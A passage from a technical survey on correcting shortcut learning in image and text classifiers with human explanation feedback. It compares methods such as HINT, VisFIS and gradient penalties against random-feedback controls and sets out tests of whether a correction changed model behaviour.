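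Concept-level feedback, such as the rule against grey that Stammer and colleagues used, can also express such an objection. When they corrected an ordinary classifier with pixel masks, its heatmaps moved to the right objects, but it still used the wrong properties of those objects. Their corrected concept-based model was almost always right when given a perfect table of attributes instead of the one extracted from each picture, so most of its errors came from extracting the attributes.

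Altering the inputs is simpler when a program can reproduce the cue. Alavi gave each training image a random colour tint, and when all four shortcuts were randomised, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, close to the accuracy of about 73% achievable from the animals alone.

Some cues are also invisible, so an annotator looking at a heatmap has nothing to mark. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces of JPEG compression that people mostly can't see, and *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) finds that both convolutional networks and transformers learn to recognise classes from combinations of spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse repeating patterns in an image. Someone who suspects compression could use a program to recompress every training image at a random quality, but they would have to know how the data were collected to suspect it.

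### Further rounds and positive feedback

The natural response to a new shortcut is to correct the model again, which Alavi's procedure, PEEL, automates. It applies a list of candidate edits, measures how much each one changes the model's score, retrains on those that matter, and repeats until no edit changes the score more than a harmless one does. On the cats and dogs, PEEL found all four shortcuts, strongest first, and its model was as accurate as one given the full list.

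Here it matters to measure the change in the model's score as well as whether its prediction flips. With eight shortcuts in the data, changing one rarely flipped a prediction because the other seven still supported it, and a test based on flipped predictions found nothing in three of five runs. A developer who deletes a patch, sees the same diagnosis and concludes that the patch is harmless could make the same mistake.

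Repeated rounds of correction only reach shortcuts that a person or program has proposed. After Alavi randomised four of the eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The results also depend on the quality of the edits. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% without correction, 72.0% with edits from an image generator and 94.1% with exact edits. On the bird photographs with the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label. People should check a sample of the edits before training on them.

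Edits can interfere with each other too. Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit and another classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets for a new image. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. On ImageNet, the method only modestly reduced the drop in accuracy for texture, from 69 points to 61. It assumes that the developer knows every shortcut in advance.

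Feedback that marks the right evidence doesn't require a list of shortcuts. A box around the car in UrbanCars would exclude the background, the pasted object and anything else outside it, even if nobody had noticed it. On the skin images, Friedrich and colleagues judged that HINT's reward for the relevant region produced heatmaps more reliably centred on the lesion than those from the gradient penalty. But Grad-CAM still highlighted 22.0% of the patch area after HINT, compared with 0.9% after the Grad-CAM penalty. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of feedback, which makes sense because the penalty removes the known shortcut and the reward makes it harder for an unknown one to replace it.

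The models Rao and colleagues trained with boxes still misclassified many waterbirds on land. A shortcut inside the box, such as the object's colour, still needs an edit or a correction to the concept.

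## When the gain does not come from the human feedback

A corrected model can do better on new data even if the content of the correction made no difference, because random marks could have any of the following effects. An explanation loss competes with the prediction loss, so it can keep a model from memorising its training examples. A penalty on one region can shrink weights that the network uses everywhere, which makes the whole model smoother. Training towards an arbitrary target adds noise, which often helps on small datasets.

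On a shifted test set, such effects can look like a successful correction. Suppose a model ignores the pictures when answering yes/no questions about them, and answers "no" 90% of the time because most training answers are "no". If 30% of the correct test answers are "no", the model scores 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. A penalty that made it answer "no" only half the time would raise the score to 50%, although the model would still ignore the pictures.

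### Random regions in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found something close to this with HINT, which trains a model's gradients to rank image regions as people do. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with human region scores, the same scores reversed, or random scores. The common answers are the same in training and test in VQA v2, but not in VQA-CP. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

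| Region scores | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Random, new every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |

All four kinds of score raised test accuracy on VQA-CP by about 8 points, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell on the training questions and on VQA v2, where the common training answers were still useful. The gain again came mostly from yes/no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" is more common in the test set. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human scores and to 66.9% with fixed random scores. No version of HINT reached 14% on questions about numbers, which depend more on the picture.

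Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions. They added a loss that pushes the model's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9%, slightly better than HINT with human scores.

The human scores had some effect. The two models trained on random scores were either both right or both wrong on 97% of test questions, but each matched the model trained on human scores in this way on only 91% to 92%. The gradients of the model trained on human scores also matched people's rankings of the regions best, although the correlation was only 0.10. For 70% of the questions that model answered correctly, the region with the largest effect according to its gradients was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

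HINT's gain on VQA-CP is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the right regions. HINT's accuracy is also weaker evidence for guiding gradients instead of attention, because the loss on gradients may only have disrupted the learned answer habits more than a loss on attention does.

Later work shows that a method can pass this test. Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS with the negative result in mind. They report that its improvement does not occur with random supervision, although one of its four objectives also helped with random regions. They also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

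### Expert masks on X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues asked whether better accuracy comes with better-placed attributions. Their first task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the positive cases coming from one source in training and from the other in the test. The second was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The mask for the first task was a circle that excluded the image edges, and the masks for the second were experts' boxes around the pneumonia.

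One method trained the network on images in which the pixels outside the mask were shuffled. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's internal features for the full image and for its shuffled version. GradMask penalised gradients outside the mask, much like the original gradient penalty, but took the gradients of the difference between the two class scores. In the table, overlap measures how closely the pixels with the largest input gradients match the mask, where 1 is a perfect match. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

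| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The method with the highest AUC on hearts did not improve overlap. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its attributions moved slightly away from the boxes. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues doubt that heatmaps can be used to diagnose whether a model has overfitted.

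That conclusion is slightly too strong for GradMask. An AUC of 0.20 means the ordinary model ranked most patients in the wrong order, as we would expect if it used the view. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, which suggests it removed much of that reliance, even though the model did not learn to recognise pneumonia well. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, since the view changes how the lungs look. On a synthetic task where the shortcut was in a separate corner of the image, overlap and AUC did rise together.

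Viviano and colleagues did not train with random masks, so we can't tell from their results how much the experts' masks contributed. Some of the gains look like a general effect of regularisation. When the X-ray view had no link to the disease in the data, ActDiff lowered the pneumonia AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, much as HINT lowered accuracy on VQA v2.

### Random words in language models

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for text, between human highlights and random words. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, detect hate speech, and judge whether a comment supports or opposes a topic. For each training text, they counted the words people had highlighted and picked the same number at random, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. They then trained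 the top layer's attention towards one set or the other.

The table gives F1 for BERT after training on 500 long film reviews, averaged over three runs. Without any attention loss, it scored 0.74.

| Attention loss | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outside the target words | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 |
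| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Human highlights gave 0.89 on average and random words 0.87. Both also helped on other kinds of review. On Yelp reviews, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.80 with a KL divergence loss on human highlights and to 0.78 with the same loss on random words. A loss that spreads attention evenly over all the words gave 0.73 on the film reviews, no better than ordinary training, so not every extra loss produces the gain.

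These gains were largest with little training data. With all 1,472 reviews, ordinary BERT reached 0.92 and the best result with an attention loss was 0.95. DeBERTa trained on 500 reviews scored 0.94 without an attention loss, which left little to improve.

In one hate-speech experiment with DeBERTa, human highlights did clearly better than random words. After training on 500 posts, F1 on similar posts was 0.39 without an attention loss, 0.45 with a KL-divergence attention loss on random words, and 0.71 with the same loss on human highlights. The advantage did not carry over to three other hate-speech collections, where the model trained on human highlights scored below the one trained without an attention loss, for example 0.33 against 0.47 on posts from a white supremacist forum.

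Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to check whether training changed which words BERT relied on. Training on 500 short film reviews with KL divergence raised the agreement between BERT's attention and the human highlights from an AUC of 0.42 to 0.80. The agreement between its SHAP scores and the highlights rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, and stayed at 0.60 when BERT was trained on random words instead of the highlights. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern with DecompX.

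To find out why random words help, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Models with an attention loss did not converge, and their loss curves looked similar for human and random targets. This supports the researchers' explanation that the attention loss adds noise, which hinders overfitting. It doesn't prove that the same effect produced the gains on correctly labelled reviews.

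Human highlights had a clearer advantage when the data contained a strong shortcut. The researchers planted one in up to 75% of 500 training film reviews by ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested BERT on reviews with the same cue, no planted cue, or the cue reversed. The table shows F1 scores for training with squared error and 75% of the reviews altered.

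| Attention target | Same cue | No planted cue | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Human highlights | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

On reviews without the planted punctuation cue, human highlights beat random words under four of the five losses. But the last column shows that the model still followed the cue almost every time it was present. The highlights helped BERT learn a second way of judging reviews, which it used when the cue was missing. They reduced reliance on the cue more when the cue was weaker. With 25% of the reviews altered, F1 on the reversed cue was 0.07 without an attention loss, 0.09 with random words and 0.27 with human highlights.

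A wider survey by Kamp and colleagues suggests that training attention on human highlights does not reliably improve performance. Average performance improved in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task, about what we would expect if the training made no difference on average. However, most of BERT's improvements were consistent when the researchers resampled its three runs.

### Meaningless masks

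In image classifiers, whether the gain comes from the human feedback depends heavily on the method. Friedrich and colleagues repeated their comparison on Decoy MNIST and the clothing images with arbitrary masks, which marked a 5 × 3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge. The table gives the change in test accuracy with these masks, in percentage points, and how much more accuracy rose with correct masks.

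| Method | Digits, arbitrary mask | Digits, extra from correct mask | Clothing, arbitrary mask | Clothing, extra from correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | +3.3 | 16.6 | +1.4 | 29.7 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | −4.2 | 22.7 | +7.9 | 12.4 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | −22.1 | 42.3 | −37.3 | 66.6 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | 0.4 | +12.2 | 6.2 |
| HINT | +4.1 | 13.6 | −3.2 | 3.1 |
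| Counterexamples | +0.3 | 19.7 | −1.2 | 30.6 |

On the digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points from meaningless masks and 18.2 from correct ones. With empty masks, which mark nothing, it gained only 3.5 points, less than the variation between runs. So the large gain required an active penalty, but the penalty didn't have to fall on the shortcut. CDEP had the largest penalty weight in the comparison, and a penalty that heavy may restrain the whole network, whichever region it falls on. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this check.

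The loss based on influence functions failed in the opposite way. Its average fall of 22.1 points had a standard deviation of 39.6 over five runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed to guessing. Almost all of the gain from the gradient penalty and counterexamples depended on marking the right pixels.

### A control with random feedback

The control that follows from these experiments is to train the same model three times: with the real corrections, with random corrections of equal size, and with none. The total gain in accuracy $A$ then splits into two parts:

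$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{random}}) + (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Only the first bracket is due to the content of the feedback. In the punctuation experiment, the F1 scores with no planted cue give

$$0.83 - 0.55 = (0.83 - 0.57) + (0.57 - 0.55) = 0.26 + 0.02$$

so the highlights account for nearly all of the gain. With KL divergence on the 500 unaltered reviews, the total gain was 0.18 and the highlights account for none of it. A developer who skipped the random run would have credited people's highlights with both gains.

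The control can mislead if the random corrections are not neutral. Herrewijnen and colleagues chose random words outside the human highlights where they could, so their random targets drew attention away from useful words. This makes the real highlights look better. In the punctuation experiment they also excluded the planted marks, so even the random targets discouraged attention to the shortcut, which makes the real highlights look worse. A developer could avoid both problems by drawing the random words from the whole text.

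Random masks are a poor control when the shortcut is large. If a background fills half of the image, a random mask of the same size will cover about half of the background, and masks that cover half of a shortcut can work nearly as well as masks that cover all of it. Swapping masks between images keeps their sizes and shapes realistic, but fails if the shortcut is always in the same place. If a hospital tag is always in the top left corner, for example, every swapped mask will still be correct.

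Training on random corrections can also lower accuracy, as it did with influence functions. On the digits, the model trained with correct masks scored 42.3 points higher than the one trained with random corrections, but only 20.2 points higher than the one trained without feedback. In such cases, the gain over the model trained without feedback is the safer figure to report.

The penalty should be equally strong in both runs. A random mask on a blank part of the image may produce a much smaller explanation loss than a mask on the shortcut, so the same λ would give a weaker penalty. The developer should choose λ separately for each run, with the same number of trials.

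Finally, a difference near zero may only mean that there were too few runs. On the 500 film reviews with KL divergence, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.02 with human highlights and 0.04 with random words. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02^2 + 0.04^2}{3}} \approx 0.026$$

so a real advantage of about 0.05 for either target could have gone unnoticed.

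## Testing whether an update changed the behaviour

Training on random feedback shows whether the content of the corrections mattered, but not what the corrected model now relies on. Five tests help to answer that, and a developer should run each one before and after the update.

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy on a shifted test set | The model still follows the shortcut |
| 2. Accuracy on inputs with only the object, and with only the shortcut | Accuracy rose, but not because the model now prefers the object |
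| 3. Agreement of unguided explanations with the mask | Training changed only the guided attribution |
| 4. Faithfulness when parts of the input change | The explanations look right but don't describe the model |
| 5. Accuracy on ordinary data | The correction also removed useful evidence |

Dembinsky and colleagues ran all five kinds of test on the same models, so their results show how often the tests disagree.

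### The benchmark

Each image showed a garment from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto a small photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and frogs. The garment's size, angle and position varied at random, and the model had to name the garment. One dataset had no shortcut. Each of the others had one of three: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background class that went with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set it matched in 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

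The experiments used two networks, each trained on 20,000 images per dataset. ResNet18, a convolutional network, started from scratch, while ViT-B/16, a transformer, had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. The results below are for ResNet18 unless stated otherwise. The transformer was more accurate before correction and had less to gain, but the general pattern was the same.

The team applied the four VisFIS objectives as corrections, separately and together. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the model on altered images, while the invariance and alignment objectives constrain its input gradient. For each objective, the team tried five penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, with five training runs at each weight.

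### Accuracy on shifted data

The sufficiency objective, which adds training on images that show only the garment, gave average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points on the shifted test set. The invariance and alignment objectives gave gains of at most 1.6 points. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and no objective had much effect when the shortcut was weak or absent.

The gains from sufficiency were clearest for the coloured square and strong background shortcuts. They were smaller for the colour cast, probably because the cast remains on the garment when the rest of the image is removed.

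These gains are somewhat optimistic because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same shifted test set. Suppose an objective has no effect, and its results at the five weights vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the five would still beat the uncorrected model by about 1.2 points on average. A gain of 1.6 points is therefore weak evidence. (An appendix mentions tuning on validation data instead, but the descriptions of the main results all refer to the shifted test set.)

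A developer without a shifted test set can't choose λ this way and will probably see smaller gains than these, because tuning λ on ordinary validation accuracy tends to give a weight that is too small.

For text, Joshi and colleagues test models by pairing sentences with versions in which a small edit reverses the meaning. A model gets credit for an example only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. This catches a model that classifies the original correctly by using a cue that the edit leaves in place.

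### The object alone and the shortcut alone

Accuracy on shifted data can rise for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the next test separates the two sources of evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues made object-only images by replacing everything except the garment with the dataset's average colour. Their shortcut-only images contain the square, the background or the colour cast without the garment, and the shortcut always matches the label. The foreground-preference score is the difference between the two accuracies:

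$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

The table works this out with invented numbers for one model and three possible updates.

| | Object only | Shortcut only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 55% | 90% | −35 |
| Update A | 80% | 30% | +50 |
| Update B | 30% | 12% | +18 |
| Update C | 88% | 90% | −2 |

Update A did what the annotator wanted. Update B raised the score by 53 points, but the model now recognises fewer objects. After update C, the model recognises objects well but can still use the shortcut as well as before. Anyone reporting the score should therefore also report both accuracies.

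The score also doesn't show which cue the model follows when the object and the shortcut disagree. In the punctuation experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues, BERT learned to judge reviews that lacked the planted cue but still followed the cue almost every time it was present. Only a test with conflicting cues, such as the shifted test set, can reveal this.

Before correction, the networks relied mainly on the coloured square at every shortcut strength, but they relied mainly on the background or colour cast only when those shortcuts were strong. Sufficiency shifted the networks towards the garment most reliably, mostly when the shortcut was the square or a strong background. Uncertainty sometimes lowered both accuracies, like update B.

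However, this test is not fully independent of the training. Sufficiency trains on the same kind of image as the object-only test, so part of the improvement may come from practice with plain backgrounds. Uncertainty trains the model to guess when the object is missing, so low shortcut-only accuracy may mean only that the model has learned to detect a missing object. The accuracy gains on shifted data make the sufficiency result more convincing. A developer could also test the model on images that place the object on random backgrounds not used in training.

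The edits must not reveal the answer either. If someone replaces a shoe in a photograph with grey, the grey patch is still shaped like a shoe. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this by covering the garment with a circle when training with the uncertainty objective.

### Agreement of unguided explanations

If training changes the guided attribution but not the unguided ones, the model may be "hacking" the explanation loss, as Ferreira and colleagues put it.

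Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of total attribution that falls on the garment. The invariance and alignment objectives raised it by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency had a smaller effect. The objectives that improved the explanations most were not the ones that improved behaviour most. The researchers relate this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

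The usefulness of this test depends on which unguided explanation the developer picks. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image, so it is likely to improve whenever the input gradient does, and in this study it usually did. A method that hides parts of the input is a better check on a gradient penalty.

### Faithfulness under perturbation

An explanation can agree with the mask and still misdescribe the model. To test for this, a program hides parts of the image in order of the importance the explanation gives them and checks when the prediction changes. If the explanation is accurate, the prediction should change sooner when the most important parts are hidden first than when the least important are.

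Dembinsky and colleagues used a version called the Decaying Degradation Score:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3 \text{ for } n \text{ steps}$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after $i$ steps of hiding the most important parts first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for hiding the least important parts first. The weight $w_i$ is 1 at the first step and shrinks after that, so early steps count most.

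None of the objectives reliably raised the faithfulness score. Invariance and alignment sometimes raised it for gradient-based explanations, while sufficiency often lowered it. With the background shortcut at 95%, sufficiency improved accuracy on shifted data and increased the preference for the garment, but lowered faithfulness for all six explanation methods. With the coloured square at 95%, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but again lowered faithfulness.

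Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case the explanations moved towards the garment further than the model's behaviour did. That is possible, but the score can also fall when a correction works perfectly. Suppose an image has four parts and a model relies only on a hospital tag in one of them. A perfect explanation ranks the tag first, so hiding it changes the prediction at once, while in the reverse order the prediction lasts until the final step. The score is

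$$1 + 0.42 + 0.125 = 1.55$$

Suppose the corrected model can recognise the disease from either of two parts showing the lungs. A perfect explanation ranks those two parts first, but the prediction does not change at the first step because the other lung is still visible. The first term therefore drops out, and the score is only 0.55. The better model scores lower even though both explanations are as good as they can be.

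Faithfulness measures are disputed for other reasons too. Kamp and colleagues studied sufficiency, which measures how much a text model's confidence changes when only the highlighted words remain. They found that it largely captures the effect of the surrounding words, and that removing those words often leaves ungrammatical fragments unlike anything in the training data. On the same datasets, the scores were positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. Accepting or rejecting an update because of one such score would be unwise.

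A faithfulness test is more useful for deciding how much to trust the explanations in test 3. A faithful explanation that highlights the hospital tag is evidence that the model still uses the tag, but an unfaithful one that highlights the lungs provides very little evidence about what the model uses.

Ying and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 when they analysed about 4 million answers from models trained to answer questions about computer-generated scenes. They grouped the answers by how faithful their explanations were, then compared the explanations' plausibility with the answers' accuracy. In the group with the most faithful explanations, answers were correct about 90% of the time when the explanation was among the most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was among the least plausible. In the group with the least faithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship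 with accuracy. These are correlations across individual answers, so they don't prove that making explanations more plausible makes answers more accurate.

The 2026 results support the view that plausibility alone is poor evidence. Ying and colleagues compared individual answers. Dembinsky and colleagues instead compared whole models before and after correction, and found that behaviour could improve while measured faithfulness fell. A developer can therefore use faithfulness to decide which explanations to believe, but not to rank models.

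The results of the two studies also differ on which objectives worked. In the 2022 study, alignment improved accuracy on shifted data slightly more than sufficiency did, and all four objectives together did best. In the 2026 study, alignment did much less than sufficiency, and the combination often lost more accuracy on ordinary data without always gaining more on shifted data. The difference is more likely to come from the input than from tuning. The 2022 models received a list of detected objects, so each explanation needed scores for only a few dozen regions instead of thousands of pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that they tuned the four weights one at a time rather than jointly, but Ying and colleagues did the same.

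### The cost on ordinary data

Accuracy on ordinary data can fall because a correction worked. Suppose a shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in ordinary data. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 95% on that data and 10% on the shifted test set. A corrected model that recognises 85% of the garments scores 85% on both. Its accuracy on ordinary data is 10 points lower only because it no longer uses the shortcut.

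To measure how much a correction harms performance, a developer can apply the same correction to data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Viviano and colleagues did this with X-rays of enlarged hearts, using equal numbers of positive cases from the two sources. Ordinary training and the gradient penalty both gave an AUC of 0.93, and GradMask gave 0.94, so neither correction reduced performance. ActDiff, the penalty on internal features, averaged 0.63 and varied widely between runs. On the data with the shortcut, ActDiff had done slightly better than ordinary training, so testing on that data alone would not have revealed the harm.

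### When the shortcut can't be removed

Test images without the shortcut may not exist, for instance if every X-ray from a hospital has a tag, but it may still be possible to add the shortcut to images where it doesn't belong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add a tag to images that have none and that the model doesn't assign to the tag's class. Their spurious score is the share of these images that the model then moves to that class. They treat a score above 0.85 as proof that a model relies on the tag, and scores below 0.1 for every class and cue as normal. When every image has a tag, swapping one hospital's tag for another's works similarly.

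Some cues cannot be added or removed. For example, a convincing edit to the size of an ovarian follicle would have to redraw the cells. The remaining option is to collect natural exceptions, such as large follicles at an early stage, and measure accuracy on each group separately. Delzer and Bender found that an uncorrected network scored 84.5% on ordinary follicle images but only 48.1% on its worst group.

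Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls, so both need reporting. Retraining a model's last layer to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities raised average accuracy over four groups from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered accuracy on the worst group from 38.2% to 35.8%.

The other tests can't replace testing on shifted data. Ying and colleagues checked whether measures taken on ordinary data could predict which of their models would do well on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on the important regions alone had a correlation of only 0.333, and adding it and two similar measures to ordinary accuracy gave 0.852, which was no improvement. But ordinary accuracy isn't a safe substitute when the shortcut is strong. In the clothing experiments, several corrections that raised accuracy on shifted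 images lowered it on ordinary ones.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

All five tests work only if someone can name the shortcut or outline the object. A correction may also have made the model rely on a cue that nobody has thought of, and inspecting heatmaps is an unreliable way to find it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to use. None of the three types of explanation they tested helped people who had not been told which cues to look for. Among people who had been told, only an explanation based on named concepts helped, and only for visible cues. Attributions also highlighted cues that a model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

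Sorting the heatmaps by computer helps only with simple cues. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a tool that groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can look for a shared shortcut. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. When the shortcut was a watermark's opacity, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On tissue images, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples, instead of the difference in colour between hospitals. The researchers hadn't planned the bar, but it was a possible shortcut, so the tool can still be useful for finding what to test next.

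Two methods also search image models for unknown shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) sorts images by where the shortcut and the task evidence appear, which directs inspectors to groups with more errors. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's internal activations into concepts and uses gradients to find suspicious ones. Suppressing these concepts substantially raised worst-group accuracy on bird and celebrity photographs. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it tests what happens when the cue is gone.

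For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate cues that merely predict the label from cues that a model uses:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and writes candidate cues as small programs that return true or false, such as a check for a particular word.
2. The program keeps the cues that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It looks at texts where the cue is present but points to the wrong label. If the model predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to the next step.
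4. A language model edits the cue out while keeping the meaning, and the program measures how far the predicted probability of the cue's label falls.

The third step needs no edited data, so it also works for cues that are hard to remove. It can't prove that the model relies on the cue, because texts with the cue may differ in other ways from texts without it.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT used 9 of the 10 cues that predicted a label, while RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, used 6. On film reviews, the method found cues that predicted the label but none that the model used, and correcting for those cues didn't help.

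The same caution applies to the clothing benchmark, where the researchers knew the shortcut and had an exact outline of every object. Neither is usually true of medical images. An image showing only the object would still contain the shortcut, because a follicle's size is part of the follicle and an X-ray's view changes how the lungs look. In such cases, a model that has not changed could still get a high foreground-preference score.
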